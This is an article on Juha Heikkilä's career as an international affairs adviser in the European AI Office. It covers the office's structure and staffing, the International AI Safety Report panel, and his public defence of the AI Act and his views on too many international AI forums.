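Heikkilä had left the robotics and AI unit by 27 October 2021, when Cécile Huet gave a presentation as its acting head. Her acting title suggests that the Commission had not yet chosen a permanent successor, so he had probably left not long before. No source gives the date of his new appointment. The earliest dated source that calls him an adviser is ITU's report on its AI Governance Day in 2024, more than two years later.

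His undated profile on the OECD site describes him as developing "the international dimension of the EU AI strategy" in talks with individual countries and groups of countries. It also lists him in an expert group that first met in 2023, so someone edited the page that year or later. By then the job title in its heading was about two years out of date.

His title also varies. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, a list of expert advisers last updated on 4 July 2025, lists him as "Adviser for Artificial Intelligence, European AI Office". A week earlier, a moderator at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a United Nations conference, introduced him as "adviser for international aspects of artificial intelligence", according to the captions in IGF's *Open Forum #30 High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025). The European Commission's *European AI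 Office* web page, which has text from after 7 May 2026, lists an "International Affairs Advisor" without giving a name.

These titles almost certainly describe the same job. The AI Office has only two adviser posts, one for international affairs and one for science, and it still had no lead scientific adviser in December 2025, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). An adviser in the office in July 2025 must therefore have been the international one. This identification relies on elimination, because no Commission page has been found that names Heikkilä as the holder of the post.

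### The European AI Office

The Commission created the office by a decision of January 2024 and announced its structure that May, with five units and the two advisers. According to Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024), the Commission turned DG CONNECT's Directorate A into the new office. That directorate had included both Heikkilä's old unit and the unit that drafted the AI Act. Lucilla Sioli stayed in charge, and Kilian Gross took over what Table.Media considered the most important unit. Huet became head of the unit for excellence in AI and robotics, the title she uses in her undated slides, *European Way to Artificial Intelligence*.

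Heikkilä probably also joined the office without changing jobs. In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) listed his affiliation as DG CONNECT. In January 2025, its successor, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), listed it as the European AI Office.

The office now has six units. EUbusiness described the work of most of the original five when the Commission announced them:

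| Unit | Main work |
|---|---|
| Regulation and Compliance | application of the AI Act |
| AI Safety | risks of the most capable general-purpose models, and ways to test and reduce them |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | funding for research and development |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | the EU's AI strategy, investment and the use of AI |
| AI for Societal Good | international projects in "AI for good" |
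| AI in Health and Life Science | medical and biological uses of AI |

The health unit is the later addition, though no source gives the exact date.

The office has its strongest legal powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform many different tasks. It can test these models, demand information and changes from the companies that provide them, and impose sanctions. It also helps national authorities apply the rest of the AI Act, and it works with AI developers and researchers on codes of practice that spell out the rules in detail.

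### The adviser's job

The office's international tasks are to promote the EU's approach to trustworthy AI, work with similar institutions abroad and support international agreements. The adviser's title and Heikkilä's OECD profile both point to this kind of work, which mostly concerns government statements and agreements.

The "AI for Societal Good" unit also works internationally, but on particular uses of AI. EUbusiness gives the examples of weather modelling, cancer diagnosis and reconstruction using "digital twins", which are detailed computer models of real objects or places. According to Major Cities of Europe's *Helen Köpman*, a biography of the unit's deputy head, the unit also builds digital twins that help cities run their services. In practice, the adviser would handle an agreement with another government to cooperate on AI, while the unit would handle a joint model for forecasting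 floods. No published document defines the boundary, so their work may overlap.

Other people in the AI Office also represent it abroad. The Commission was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten governments and institutions launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. When the network met in Vancouver in 2025, Sioli was the one person from the AI Office named in the Australian government's photo caption. Heikkilä mentioned the EU's membership on a panel at the IGF in June 2025, but no source places him at any meeting of the network, the G7 or the Council of Europe, or at the talks with individual countries that his profile mentions.

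### The AI safety report and the OECD group

After the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a scientific report on advanced AI. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, and the EU chose Heikkilä. Panel members advised Bengio on the content and agreed to promote the findings at home. The panel included researchers, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as well as government and EU officials, such as Heikkilä and the American member.

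The first full report came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Ninety-six experts contributed, including the panel. They reviewed the evidence on what general-purpose AI could do, its risks and how to reduce them. They grouped the risks into malicious use (such as cyberattacks and biological weapons), malfunctions (such as bias and loss of human control), and wider effects on jobs, markets and privacy. They made no policy recommendations.

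Official concerns had changed considerably since 2017, when Heikkilä's director-general dismissed rules for Hollywood-style AI as too speculative. Seven years later, an official from the same department was advising on a report with a section on loss of control. That section is not evidence of Heikkilä's own opinions, because the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content and, according to its disclaimer, it does not represent the views of any particular adviser. The EU also had a representative on the panel for the next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

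Heikkilä's profile lists him as a member of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures. According to its *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023), the group aimed to assess possible future milestones in AI, with their benefits, risks and solutions, so that policymakers could act. The summary refers to the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. That would explain why nothing he said there is public.

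### Trust and the breadth of the AI Office

At the ITU's AI Governance Day in 2024, Heikkilä gave an overview of the AI Act, which he called "the first comprehensive, horizontal, and legally binding regulation globally". "Horizontal" means that it covers all sectors of the economy. He explained that the Act would take effect in phases and that enforcement would combine checks before a system goes on sale with supervision afterwards. He described the checks for high-risk systems as decentralised, with "notified bodies" in each country testing whether a system meets the requirements. The AI Office in Brussels, however, supervises general-purpose models directly.

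His main argument was that trust is "the sine qua non for uptake" and uptake is "the sine qua ...". If that is right, rules that make AI trustworthy help the economy instead of holding it back.

Many officials held this position. In CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*, Sioli called innovation policy and trust policy "two sides of the same coin", the phrase Heikkilä had used in 2019 for robotics and AI. The French and British ministers who introduced the 2025 safety report wrote that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety".

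The second half of the argument is hard to dispute, because an unused system benefits nobody. The first half is too strong. People often use technology they distrust when it is convenient or their employer requires it. Heikkilä's argument also requires that legal rules make people trust AI, and ITU's account includes no evidence from him for that. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that hospitals, banks and public authorities may hold back from AI if they can't tell whether a system is safe or who is liable when it fails.

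Heikkilä also said that the AI Office was much broader than the safety institutes in some other countries, because it also dealt with research, innovation, deployment and international engagement. That description was accurate. The founding *Mission Statement* (2024) of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes calls its members "technical organisations", while the AI Office also enforces a law and funds research. But the office does much of a safety institute's work too. In *Looking ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) compared it with the UK's institute and found overlapping mandates and several shared functions. They suggested that the two develop standards together and cooperate in their international work.

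The office had a broad remit but was slow to fill its senior safety posts. The AI Safety unit had no head from the office's launch in June 2024 until December 2025, when Bertuzzi reported the appointment of Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy. The unit most concerned with dangerous models therefore had no permanent leader when the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

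In July 2025, the AI Office and two other members of the safety network ran the cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes the office's part.

By June 2026 the office was much better staffed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in the AI Safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported. She was answering Piotr Müller, a Polish member who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. His question followed revelations about Mythos,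 a model from the American company Anthropic.

The Commission also appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts that month, with a focus on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel gives the office outside expertise, but it cannot replace a senior scientist on staff.

So the criticism was fair for the first year and a half but much weaker by mid-2026. About 70% of the staff worked outside the safety unit, which also supports what Heikkilä said about breadth.

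### Defending the AI Act abroad

Heikkilä made his fullest public statement as adviser at the IGF session on 26 June 2025. The other speakers were from the OECD, the Indian government, Meta and the consultancy EY. There are two transcripts, IGF's captions and the one in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025). Both contain errors but agree on the substance of what he said.

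The moderator, former Japanese official Yoichi Iida, told Heikkilä that some people found the AI Act too strict. Heikkilä replied that the Act regulates only uses of AI that are too harmful or too risky to leave without safeguards, not the technology itself. The Commission estimated that 80% or perhaps 85% of AI systems would be unaffected. He said that the Act treats European, Asian and American companies alike, and that without it the member states would have passed their own laws, leaving companies with a patchwork of rules.

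His point about a patchwork is the strongest, because the realistic alternative to one EU law was several national ones. The claim that the Act regulates only uses is incomplete, because its rules for general-purpose models apply to the models themselves, and the AI Office classifies some of those models as posing systemic risks. The 80–85% figure counts every system equally, whether it is a simple spam filter or software that helps a hospital choose treatments, so the Act could still be a heavy burden on the companies it covers.

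Five months later, the Commission proposed amendments, known as the AI omnibus, to keep the Act "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly", evidently accepting that at least some of the complaints had merit. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the amendments on 7 May 2026.

Iida was more complimentary about the code of practice for general-purpose models, which was still in preparation. He said that Japanese companies had been impressed by how open the process was and that the text reflected many of their comments.

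### Too many forums

Heikkilä gave two reasons for the EU's international work on AI. The EU wanted to promote its goals, including "trustworthy human centric AI" and fair conditions for companies worldwide, and to keep international declarations from conflicting with its own strategy and laws. The second reason largely explains why the Commission needs an adviser like him. Once the EU had a binding AI law, a loosely worded summit statement could cause it legal or political trouble, so someone had to check the drafts against that law.

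He said this work took place at the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the safety network, the AI summits and, through the member states, the UN. He used "we" to mean the EU, so his list does not show which meetings he attended himself.

He then argued that there were too many of these forums and that so many events and initiatives were "not necessarily sustainable in the long run". He welcomed the 2024 merger of the Global Partnership on AI with the OECD's work, since their expert groups had overlapped. UN member states had agreed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. He called the panel "quite a crucial component". He was warier of the dialogue and wanted it to take place alongside existing UN events, as the compact provided, without duplicating other work.

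Melinda Claybaugh of Meta largely agreed. She said that the various sets of principles were already similar and that governments should connect them instead of writing more. She worried that a company with a global product would face different demands in each country.

Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry had other priorities. He said that a few companies in a few countries held the real power in AI. He wanted poorer countries to have affordable computing power, training data that included their languages, and a part in making decisions. He did not dispute the principles either, but said that everyone said the same things at every forum and the difficulty was acting on them.

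Singh's remarks point to a problem with streamlining that Heikkilä did not discuss. Fewer meetings would save time for everyone, including small countries that can't send delegates to all of them. But the forums have different members, so closing or merging them also changes who gets a say. According to Lucia Russo, the OECD's speaker, only six of the merged partnership's 44 members were outside the OECD. A UN dialogue is open to every country, so it may be the forum that governments outside the smaller groups need most, even if it repeats discussions that the EU has already had elsewhere.

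Heikkilä said that many of the initiatives used a risk-based approach like the AI Act's, including the principles and code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 agreed in its Hiroshima Process. They did, but the G7 code is voluntary. By April 2025, twenty companies had published reports on how they followed it, which Iida admitted were "a little bit difficult to read and understand". Under the AI Act, companies have to comply or face sanctions. Governments that agree on a risk-based approach can still disagree about whether any rules should be binding.

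At the end, a Japanese academic asked how governing AI differed from governing the internet. Heikkilä, who had spent well over a decade funding robots, answered that "there is more to AI than what is on the Internet" and gave robots and self-driving cars as examples. He thought internet governance might offer some inspiration but was broadly different. His answer was slightly awkward at a conference on internet governance, whose moderator hoped to see AI discussed there too. Singh agreed about the difference but thought the forum's methods could still be a useful guide.

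That session and the British list of 4 July 2025 are the latest dated evidence that Heikkilä held the post. The Commission's web page shows that the office still had an international affairs adviser post after May 2026, but does not show who held it.
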